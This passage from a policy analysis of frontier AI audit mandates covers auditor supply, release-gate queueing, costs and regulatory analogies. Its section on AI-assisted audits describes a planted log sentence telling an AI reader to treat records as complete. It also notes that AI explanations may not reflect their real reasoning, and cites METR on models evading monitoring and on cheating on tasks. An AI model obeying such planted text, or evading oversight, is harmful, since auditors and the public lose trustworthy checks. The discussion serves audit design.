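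METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic provides a check on *m*. About two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months, and covered one main question at one company. At that depth, 34 person-months would be enough for about five questions. That amount of work seems plausible for an AAL-2 audit and more than enough for a compliance audit of a developer with well-organized records.

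The prices may also be too low. IFP's figure assumes a government salary of $195,200, but METR's job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offers $250,000 to $450,000 before benefits, and more for exceptional people. At the midpoint of that range, with IFP's ratio for overheads, a tester would cost about $630,000 a year, and the same 34 person-months would cost $1.8 million. An auditor who kept the price at $1 million could do only a little over half as much work.

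A change in *f* would matter more than any of this. If the number of models above 10^26 operations grows by the same percentage each year, from 30 in 2027 to 200 in 2030, developers will produce about 94 new ones in 2030. Auditing each once at AAL-1 would occupy 80 to 160 testers full-time, roughly two to four times the 45 now at METR and Apollo. A legislature that wanted every model audited would need to plan years ahead for the profession to grow.

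Deeper access would also take up much of the available testers' time. Apollo Research argued in September that outsiders need to be embedded in a developer with the same access as employees, because tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedding two testers at each of ten developers all year would take 240 person-months, or 44 percent of METR's and Apollo's combined technical time, not counting the yearly audits themselves.

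### What limits the number of auditors

Developers compete with auditors for the same people, and they can offer shares as well as high salaries. Audit firms could raise their fees to pay staff more, but hiring from METR or the Center would not increase the total number of auditors.

Many frontier AI experts own shares in a frontier developer, according to Brundage and colleagues, and former employees often can't sell theirs quickly because several of the companies are private. Excluding everyone who holds shares could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs. Under that rule, an engineer who left Larkfield last year could disclose any shares and join the audit as a subcontractor with one narrow technical task. It is unclear whether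 the Illinois ban on financial interests covers a subcontractor's shares.

Secrecy reduces the number further. Larkfield may not want an auditor who spent the previous month inside a competitor and still remembers what they learned there. If every developer insisted that its testers work for no rival that year, METR's and Apollo's 45 people would have to split into ten teams of four or five. Each team would probably lack the expertise for some of the risks. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information, even when they are the best people for the job.

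Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", people who may read the other side's confidential documents but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. Frontier auditors could do the same by letting two people see Larkfield's training methods and report only their conclusions to colleagues. That would protect the secrets, but it would be hard to replace either person if they fell ill.

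Someone also has to set up secure offices or laptops for the auditors before the first audit of a company. Auditors can reuse this setup in later audits of the same company, so they should be able to perform more audits after the first year even if nobody hires more staff.

Computing power could limit audits more than it does now. In July the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. A small evaluator has no comparable access and may depend on free credits from the developer. IFP budgets about 8 percent of staff and overhead costs for computing, or $80,000 for every $1 million. If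 Larkfield's own staff spent $2 million on computing to find out what a model could do, an auditor with $80,000 would find it hard to contradict their findings.

### Consortia and academics

Consortia would help mainly by reducing *q*, because an accounting firm leading the audit would need an evaluator only for the technical questions. "Flow-down" agreements would bind the evaluator to the same duties of confidentiality and independence as the accounting firm. Brundage and colleagues point out that information security already has a well-established supply of outside testers, so a consortium could hire one to find out who can copy Larkfield's weights and save the frontier specialists for questions about the model.

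A consortium makes better use of scarce testers but doesn't increase their number. If ten accounting firms each bid for an audit and named the same METR employee as their specialist, all ten bids would depend on one person. Illinois could spot this afterward, because each audit report must list the people who worked on the audit.

Universities are a more promising source of new people. A hundred academics each working one month a year would supply 100 person-months, more than the 86 that ten Illinois audits might need from testers. But developers would have to vet a hundred people for access to secrets, rather than the seven or eight full-time testers who could do the same work. Someone experienced would have to supervise the academics, and a student who hoped to work at Larkfield after graduating would have a conflict of interest.

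Auditors could also save time by sharing tests. IFP assumes that once the Center has built a set of evaluations, it can run them for many years without major changes and move the engineers to other work. That looks optimistic for frontier models, since Anthropic's benchmarks are already becoming less able to distinguish between them. A shared test of whether a company keeps complete release records would stay useful much longer.

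### Audits by AI systems

AI could greatly reduce the work of an audit, because so much of that work is reading. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly, guessed the answer, or failed because the question was faulty. METR already used an AI system for some of this reading when it evaluated GPT-5. An auditor at Larkfield could have an AI system read every release log and flag any test with a missing or suspicious date, whereas a person would have time to read only a sample.

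If reading takes 60 percent of an audit and an AI system does it ten times faster, the whole audit takes 46 percent as long as before. If people re-read a tenth of the records to check the system's work, the audit takes 52 percent as long, so the same staff can complete nearly twice as many. Interviews and arguments about what counts as a material deviation would take just as long as before, however fast the system reads.

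Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower audit costs over time, but warn that auditors may spend the savings on more computing power as the consequences of missing a problem grow. Developers also use AI, and if it helps Larkfield train twice as many models and run twice as many tests, its auditor will have twice as many logs to read.

Auditors may find it difficult to choose an AI system to work with, because the best ones belong to the companies under audit. If an auditor used Larkfield's model to audit Larkfield, a flaw in the model could affect both the evidence and the auditor's main tool for checking it. A rival's model might be more independent, but using it could mean sending Larkfield's secrets to the rival's servers. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model on secure machines, though it would be somewhat less capable.

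An AI system could also be easier to fool than a person in some ways. A Larkfield employee who wanted to hide a late test could add a sentence to the log telling any AI system that read it to treat the record as complete. A human auditor would find the sentence suspicious, but an AI system might obey it. If the auditor used the same system for every client, the same trick could work in every audit.

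Auditors can measure some of these failures by planting errors. If Larkfield has 2,000 test records, the auditor could secretly alter copies of 40, mix them in with the rest, and count how many the system finds. Finding 38 would suggest that the system catches about 95 percent of errors of that kind. The result would be much weaker evidence of how well it catches deceptions the auditor had not thought of.

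Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see. This would be useful where Larkfield refuses to show anyone its training methods, but nobody on the audit team could check the summary against the original. A second auditor allowed to read a random part of the material could check it, but the audit would then need a trusted person again.

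Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature whether a person or an AI system read the records. If a virologist on her team judged the 400 questions adequate, she could ask him why and look at his record on earlier audits. An AI system can produce a fluent explanation that does not match how it reached its answer, so she would learn more from its score on the planted errors than from its explanation.

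## Whether audits would delay releases

If auditors are short of staff, some audits will be late. Late audits would delay releases, as critics warn, only if the law required developers to wait for the audit before releasing a model.

### Three ways to connect an audit to a release

Suppose Larkfield plans to release a model on June 1.

A yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois, does not directly affect the release date. The auditor might check in September whether staff ran the 400 questions before June 1. By then the public would have had the model for months, so a late audit would delay only the report. The Illinois General Assembly made the yearly disclosure statement a condition of operating in the state, but Larkfield can file one without an audit.

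In a release review, outside evaluators test a new model because it is about to be released. They publish their findings before or after the launch, but the developer can launch on schedule even if the testing is unfinished. Most of METR's work on new models is of this kind.

Under a release gate, Larkfield may not launch until the auditor has finished. The delay is the time spent waiting for an auditor, completing the audit, and making any repairs and re-checks, minus any of that time that overlaps with work Larkfield still had to do on the model. If an auditor can start on May 1 and needs three months, the launch moves to August 1. If the auditor is busy with a competitor until August, the launch moves to November.

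### How a yearly audit could still slow a model down

A yearly audit can delay a release because the staff who answer the auditor's questions are often the ones who test new models. If Larkfield's six testers each spend two weeks with the auditor in May, the June release could slip by up to two weeks. Larkfield can mostly avoid this by scheduling the audit for a quieter month, since Illinois does not say when in the year it must happen.

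An audit can also delay a release by uncovering a problem. Suppose the auditor finds in October that nobody recorded who approved Larkfield's last release. Larkfield could legally go ahead with its November release, but its lawyers would probably want the approval process fixed first, because a second violation after a written warning would look very bad in court.

Fear of a bad report can delay a release even before the audit begins. If the 400 questions are running a day late and staff know that an auditor will read the logs, they may hold the model until June 2. It seems odd to count this delay as a drawback of the audit, since Larkfield had already promised to finish the test before release. But nervous managers could also require three more signatures that make nobody safer, which would be a real drawback.

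Nobody has measured these effects, because the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Any delays are likely to last days or weeks.

### Why queues grow sharply

Under a release gate, the wait for an auditor can be much longer than the audit. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is

wait = service time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where service time is the average length of an audit and *u* is now the share of time that the auditor is busy. For a three-month audit it gives the following waits:

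| Share of time the auditor is busy | Average wait before the audit starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 27 months |
| 95% | 57 months |

With an auditor who is busy 90 percent of the time, Larkfield would wait 30 months, including the audit itself.

The wait grows so fast because an auditor can clear a backlog only in the time that new work leaves free. Suppose three months of extra work piles up. An auditor who normally spends half the time on new work clears it in six months. An auditor who is normally 90 percent busy needs 30 months, and another backlog will probably build up before then. A regulator that requires audits before release should therefore worry if its auditors rarely have an idle week.

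The formula assumes that a single auditor takes developers in the order they arrive, models become ready at random times, audits vary a lot in length, and the queue has been running long enough for the average wait to level off. If developers request audits faster than the auditor can complete them, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing. Based on the earlier rough estimate of testers' time, that could happen if every release needed an audit.

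For frontier AI, these assumptions are mostly too pessimistic. If every audit took exactly three months, the average wait for an auditor who is busy 90 percent of the time would fall by half, to 13.5 months. Pooling auditors helps even more. When five auditors share one queue and each is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is about four and a half months. With ten, it is two months, because one of them is usually about to finish. But pooling works only if any auditor can take any developer. If Larkfield refuses auditors who have recently worked for a competitor, and that rules out four of the five, it has to wait for the one who remains.

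Shared deadlines would make developers wait longer for an audit. Five auditors who do ten three-month audits a year between them are busy half the time. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait is about five days. If all ten developers ask for an audit on January 1, five have to wait three months. A state can prevent this with yearly audits by giving developers different due dates. It can't stagger releases the same way, since developers may want to launch at the same time as a rival. Developers could book an auditor months ahead, but if a model wasn't ready on the booked date, the slot would go unused or later audits would be delayed.

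### How long outside testers get now

Today developers mostly set the launch date, and the testers fit in what they can. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that companies and evaluators had disclosed by April 2026, using an AI model and checking some of its results. Here are some of them:

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
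|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
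| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't disclose how long testers had, so the known testing periods may not be typical. The longest clearly documented period among recent models was for GPT-5, which METR could access four weeks before release. Testers may have had longer in the past. OpenAI's outside testers began work on GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, though nobody has said how long each tester had.

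The EU's Code of Practice says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 says the same amount of time is often necessary for substantially new systems. A rule guaranteeing auditors 20 business days before release would have given the UK institute 17 more with Claude Opus 4.6, but might have added none for GPT-5. So if an auditor had been available immediately, the rule would have delayed these models by between zero and three and a half weeks.

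A shortage of time now leads to shallower testing rather than later releases. Apollo Research had early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model without one. In April, the UK institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked before OpenAI released it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI had changed the safeguards to address a problem, and the public had to rely on the company's assurance that the change was enough.

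A developer can also skip a tester altogether. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026) described reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic.

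### Releases that governments have held up

The clearest case of a release held back for outside testing is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), two White House offices asked the company in June 2026 to give the model to a small group first, which was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The group had 20 partners, and the government wanted to test the model's security before wider release, according to details OpenAI shared with its employees (Quartz, 2026). The preview began on June 26. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did more testing, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the model was released to the public on July 9.

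The general public therefore waited up to 13 days longer. The added delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI might have staged the launch anyway. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a government access process, but a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". Officially, OpenAI chose the release date, but it had promised to hold the model back at the government's request and broadened access only after the extra tests and meetings.

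Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was off the market for longer, because of a government restriction rather than an audit. Three days after the model's June 9 release, the government restricted foreigners' access to it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The company trained a new filter, the Center tested it, and access returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If that is right, testers with an agreed scale for judging such bypasses might have prevented the 19-day interruption.

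Developers also choose to delay models. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to improve safety and security, and its chief executive said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's delay is longer than some outside testers have had to test a model, and Astra's probably is too, so a one-month delay for an audit would not be unprecedented.

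### The 30-day federal window

President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (TechTarget, *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*). The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Still, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release plans.

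The executive order's 30-day limit can protect against queues in only part of the process. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, and the public usually gets it later still, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A developer may also ask the government beforehand whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no deadline for responses, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says could make planning harder. If officials were short of staff, Larkfield might wait six weeks for an answer before its 30 days began.

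The government finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers can plan for a known 30-day delay much more easily than for unpublished rules.

### The bottleneck in European medical devices

Medical device certification in the European Union became backlogged under the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017. The regulation requires manufacturers of most devices above the lowest risk class to get a certificate from a *notified body* before selling them. Notified bodies are inspection organisations, mostly private firms, that a national authority has approved. The regulation demanded more evidence about each device and made existing notified bodies apply for approval again.

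The first one passed in January 2019. The regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By then only 20 had passed, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. The number reached 36 by early 2023 and about 50 by 2025.

Devices with old certificates could stay on sale until May 2024 at the latest. Of the almost 23,000 old certificates, about 17,000 were due to expire in the first five months of that year. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. A certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. At that rate, the notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. Manufacturers were partly responsible, because many applied late or sent incomplete files.

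In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if the manufacturer applied by May 2024 and met other conditions. Legislators evidently preferred to delay the mandate rather than leave hospitals without equipment. The extension covered devices already on sale, but manufacturers still had to wait for a certificate before selling a new device.

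Critics of AI audits can fairly cite this as proof that an audit requirement can take effect before there are enough people to do the audits. But the notified bodies had to deal with thousands of manufacturers and a separate file for each device or group of devices, whereas Illinois needs about ten audits a year and doesn't require auditors to be approved. The European experience is more relevant to a law that would require every frontier model to pass an audit before release, especially if only accredited auditors could do the audits. Such a law could avoid the worst of the backlog by approving auditors first and starting the requirement on different dates for different developers.

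### Assessors for American defence contractors

The US Department of Defense has a similar problem on a larger scale with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. The first version, from 2020, would have required nearly all of the department's roughly 300,000 suppliers to get an outside certificate. In 2021 the department redesigned the scheme so that most could assess themselves.

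The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would still need an outside assessment every three years, or around 25,500 assessments a year. The scheme had roughly 80 authorised assessment firms in late 2025, so each would eventually have to complete about 320 a year, more than one every working day. The department is phasing the requirement in over three years, starting mainly with self-assessments in November 2025. It scheduled outside certificates to become a general requirement for the relevant new contracts a year later.

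A company without the required CMMC status can't win the contract. But a company that meets at least 80 percent of the scoring requirements, and has no serious gaps, can receive a conditional certificate and has 180 days to fix the rest. Officials can also postpone the requirement to a later stage of a contract.

A rule requiring AI models to pass an audit before release could also allow conditional certificates. If Larkfield's auditor found that the model was safe enough but that the records of one test were incomplete, Larkfield could release the model on June 1 and complete the records by November. This wouldn't work for a defect that made the model dangerous, such as a filter that failed to block requests for help with a biological weapon.

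The CMMC figures are weak evidence of whether there are enough frontier auditors, because the scheme has thousands of times as many clients. However, the supply of frontier auditors is easier to disrupt. A defence contractor turned away by one assessor has dozens of others to try, but if one of three qualified frontier auditors spent the spring investigating a serious incident, a third of the supply would be unavailable.

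### The case for audits before release

Illinois auditors could report many months after a model came out. If Larkfield's model could help someone make a biological weapon, a finding the following February would come too late. The delay would be worst for a model whose weights anyone can download, since Larkfield could never recall the copies. Supporters of a gate therefore want the audit done before release, when it can still prevent harm.

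Sexton argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for its most powerful AI models. He points out that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block a model. In his view, the alternative to pre-release review is the White House's current case-by-case intervention rather than free release, and the order against Fable 5 did not come from a systematic evaluation. Pre-release review with published rules could be more predictable.

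Before the current laws, NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a federal report on AI accountability, recorded a recommendation that developers undergo outside audits of their models and governance both before and after deployment. It also cited a proposal for a minimum testing period before release, including a minimum time for outside researchers and auditors. That would address short testing windows, such as the three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. A common minimum would also keep a developer who gave testers a month from losing customers to one who gave them a week.

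### The objection from delay

Sexton concedes that frontier models come out every few months while government agencies can take years. One of his examples is the Food and Drug Administration, which in June approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. On METR's latest trend, the length of task that AI models can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 every three months, so a model held for three months before release would come out somewhat behind its newest rivals abroad. After the 30-month wait in the queueing example, task length would have grown by a factor of over 300, and there would be little point in releasing the model.

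Supporters can reply that a gate could last 20 business days instead of three months, begin while the developer is still adding safeguards, and apply only to models much more capable than any already audited. But with an early start, any late change to the safeguards would need at least a short re-check, a drawback that GPT-5.5 illustrates.

Delay can also make people less safe. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders repair them, and they go without that help while its release is delayed. Sexton proposes letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use the model first, much as OpenAI gave 20 partners early access. But 20 is a small number, and OpenAI listed cyber defenders among the people who were excluded from its limited preview. Giving early access to more defenders would help more of them but would also make a leak or misuse more likely.

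More time would not answer every question either. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, could complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also wrote that outsiders can't use traditional pre-deployment tests to find out whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Larkfield could also keep using its model internally while the public waited. Legislators could require an audit before internal use too, but then an auditor's backlog would delay research as well as products.

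A gate would also put more pressure on auditors. If a new model were going to earn Larkfield $5 million a day, waiting 20 business days (28 calendar days) would cost it about $140 million, a couple of hundred times the price of a limited audit. Larkfield would be very unhappy with an auditor who wanted another week to investigate a strange result. Random assignment of auditors and re-checks of their work would therefore matter much more than they do for a yearly report.

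Lawmakers who require an audit before release must also decide what happens if the auditor misses the deadline. If the developer may then release the model, a backlog can't cause long delays, but models will be released unaudited when auditors are busiest. If the developer must keep waiting, an understaffed auditor can block a harmless model for months. A legislature could apply the stricter rule to models with downloadable weights or a large increase in dangerous abilities, where a mistake would be hardest to undo, and let developers release other models once the deadline passes.

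## What audits cost and whether they favour large firms

A yearly audit takes the developer's money and staff time even when it doesn't delay a release. Part of the expense is fixed. Larkfield's auditor has to learn how the company works, read its framework and arrange secure access to its records, whether Larkfield earns $500 million a year or $10 billion. At $10 billion, the company can spread that fixed expense over twenty times as much revenue. If the expense is large enough, a startup may decide not to compete, which would leave more of the market to a few large firms.

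### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Brundage and colleagues expect the fee for an AAL-2 audit to be at least about $1 million. A $1 million fee is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million Illinois threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion in revenue.

The developer's own staff also have to find the logs, give interviews and respond to the draft report. No good figures exist yet for what this costs in an AI audit. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's own auditors, suggests that outside fees made up almost half the total cost of audits of companies' financial controls, so internal costs were slightly higher than the fees. Engineers at AI companies are expensive and first audits tend to be messy, so $0.5 million to $3 million seems a reasonable range for the internal cost of an AI audit. At $1 million a year per person, that is equivalent to between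 half a person and three people working on the audit full-time for a year.

| Annual revenue | Fee alone ($1 million) | With $0.5 million of staff time | With $3 million of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (exempt in Illinois) | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| $500 million | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.04% |

The table exaggerates the gap a little, because a larger developer has more models and staff to examine. But costs probably rise much more slowly than revenue. In a survey that GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent $1 million to $1.3 million internally on financial controls, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

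The critics are right that an audit is a greater burden on a smaller developer, but it still costs a developer at the Illinois threshold less than 1 percent of revenue. An audit also costs little compared with building a frontier model. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Newer chips are cheaper to use, though developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. An audit costing $1.5 million to $4 million would add 1 to 3 percent to the cost of that one training run, which is unlikely to deter a company that can afford the run.

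For a company with $50 million in revenue, an audit bill of up to 8 percent of that could be a heavy burden. Illinois avoids this by exempting independent companies of that size.

### Staying below the threshold

An exemption removes the burden from small firms but gives firms near the threshold a reason not to grow past it. Unusually many firms then end up just below the threshold, which economists call *bunching*.

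Suppose Larkfield expects revenue of $505 million and keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar as profit. If it turned away slightly more than $5 million of business to stay below the $500 million threshold, it would lose about $2 million in profit and avoid an audit that might cost $4 million. If it expected $520 million, it would have to give up $8 million in profit to avoid the same audit. With these numbers, staying below the threshold saves money only for a company that would otherwise exceed it by less than $10 million. The range would be somewhat wider in practice, because a company that crosses the threshold must also publish a framework and file reports.

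A cheaper option would be to move a large contract from December to January, which could postpone the audit by a year. But a frontier developer whose revenue is growing quickly would soon cross the threshold anyway. Splitting the company in two wouldn't help, since Illinois counts the revenue of all affiliates together.

Developers could also stay under the computing limit by stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations. That would usually be a much bigger sacrifice than an audit for a company trying to build the best model in the world, but it might appeal to a large company that only wants a decent model for its own products.

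The threshold could also encourage takeovers. One study that GAO reviewed found that the costs of being a listed company led some smaller private firms to sell themselves to a listed company instead of going public. Similarly, an AI company that already has an auditor could add Larkfield's models to its existing audit for less than Larkfield would pay for its own. But the saving might be a couple of million dollars, which would rarely decide a takeover worth billions.

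### Open-weight and foreign developers

A developer that lets anyone download its model may have spent heavily on computing and earned little from the model. The Illinois revenue test exempts such a developer if it is independent, but not if it belongs to a large group, as Meta's and Alibaba's AI teams do. A law with only a computing threshold would cover the independent developers too, but a nonprofit or startup would then pay the same fixed cost as a large company. Audits of open-weight developers might be slightly cheaper, because the auditor can test the downloadable model without special access, but checking records and interviewing staff would take the same work.

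In a letter asking Governor Pritzker to veto the bill, NetChoice (2026) warned that frontier development would move to "more hospitable jurisdictions". Larkfield could not escape the audit by moving its office out of Illinois, because the law applies based on where a developer's users are. It would have to stop serving a state with nearly 4 percent of the American population to avoid a cost of less than 1 percent of its revenue. The warning makes more sense for a national mandate, or if many states each required a different audit.

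A foreign developer that ignored the law would save perhaps $4 million a year, which is hardly a decisive advantage. Foreign developers would gain much more if a required pre-release audit delayed their American competitors by months.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley did to smaller companies

The best evidence on compulsory audits of internal controls comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB. Managers of listed companies must assess their company's financial controls every year, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. The audit requirement has never applied to companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for them, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

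#### Costs

Small companies pay more for audits relative to their size. In 2006 GAO reported that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. These fees cover the audit of the accounts as well as the work required by Sarbanes-Oxley, so small companies would have paid proportionally more even without the law.

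GAO tried to isolate the cost of the controls audit by looking at 98 companies that lost their exemption from it between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees had risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared, and rose by $47,000 the year after. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies. The cost seems to have been much higher when auditors were new to the work. Another study found that fees rose by more than 50 percent for companies that became subject to the rule between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 percent for those already subject to it.

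The same early surge could happen with AI audits. If auditors are unsure what regulators expect, they may check too much, and the first Illinois audits could cost well over $1 million.

#### Bunching

Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, counted companies by the value of their publicly held shares, from $50 million to $150 million. He fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the $75 million threshold and used it to predict how many companies should be just below the threshold. Before Sarbanes-Oxley, the prediction was about right. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more observations just below the threshold than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13 percent. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010.

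This is good evidence that some companies shrank to avoid the rules, but not of how much the rules cost. Dharmapala points out that a small amount of bunching just below the threshold could mean either that compliance is cheap or that staying below it is expensive.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, estimated the cost of the rules from how much extra debt companies accepted to avoid them. Companies stayed below the thresholds mainly by replacing shares with debt, and too much debt is costly. The study estimated that each of three sets of disclosure and governance rules, including the audit of controls, cost companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of their market value. These figures are one-off reductions in company value, not yearly costs, and they depend on how costly the extra debt really was.

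#### Delisting and new listings

Another worry was that Sarbanes-Oxley would drive companies off the stock market. Ehud Kamar, Pinar Karaca-Mandic and Eric Talley compared takeovers of American companies with takeovers of foreign ones that the law did not cover. Their results suggest that the law pushed small firms into private ownership in the year after it passed but had little effect on larger ones. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), an earlier version of the bunching study, found that regulatory costs did not significantly drive listed companies to go private. Much of the expense comes at the start, so a company that has already paid it has less reason to leave.

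The 2022 version also used data on 21,066 venture-backed startups to estimate that a startup's average yearly chance of going public after 2000 would have been 0.96 percent without Sarbanes-Oxley, instead of 0.95 percent. The effect is so small partly because many of these startups would have been exempt, which is encouraging for the Illinois threshold.

#### Benefits

Investors seem to value the audits somewhat. Several studies that GAO reviewed found signs that investors were more uncertain about newly listed companies eligible for exemptions, and that these companies had to sell their shares at a larger discount. But the exemptions came as a package, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the exemption from the audit of controls. The audits also missed many problems. Among companies that later had to correct their accounts, auditors had given an unfavourable opinion on the controls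 in 34 percent of cases and a favourable one in the rest.

The benefits may not exceed the costs for a small firm. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold to compare similar companies that did and didn't have to comply. Compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but on balance it reduced the market value of small firms. The accounting researchers Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told Congress that regulation also has indirect costs that may not depend on a firm's size. If so, exempting small firms would not protect larger ones from these costs.

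These studies mostly measure the effects on companies with close to $75 million in publicly held shares. The Illinois threshold is far higher relative to the price of an audit, so the direct burden on firms near it should be lighter. But Sarbanes-Oxley audits protect a company's own investors, while AI audits mainly protect the public, so a developer has more reason to avoid them.

### What GDPR did to small technology firms

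Critics have stronger evidence from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Three of these studies cover different parts of the technology industry.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and analytics. A week after GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising vendors, where regulators were paying the most attention. The timing is convincing evidence that GDPR caused the initial drop, but a study of a few months can't show much about the long run.

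Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that new apps then arrived at half the previous rate. The law affected apps throughout the store, so it is hard to find an unaffected group to compare them with, and other changes to the store could account for part of the drop.

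In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in technology startups in the EU and the United States. They found that after the law took effect, the EU had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller. The comparison removes worldwide trends in investment. But some American startups also had to comply because they had European users. Investors might also have moved money from Europe to America, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

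There are two reasons not to expect similar effects from an Illinois audit. First, GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many of these firms depended on, whereas the audit clause doesn't restrict what developers can build. Second, GDPR covers firms of nearly every size, so its effects are better evidence of what might happen if a legislature applied AI audits to every startup.

However, the vendor study suggests that an audit requirement could hurt even exempt companies. Websites may have preferred large vendors because these seemed legally safer. A hospital might likewise prefer an AI supplier with an audit report, and an exempt startup would then have to buy an audit or lose the sale.

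No study has yet measured how an AI audit mandate affects development timelines or concentration among developers. Even after the first Illinois audits, about ten companies will be too few for researchers to test whether firms cluster just below a regulatory threshold, so they will probably have to rely on interviews, invoices and release dates.

### Concentration among auditors

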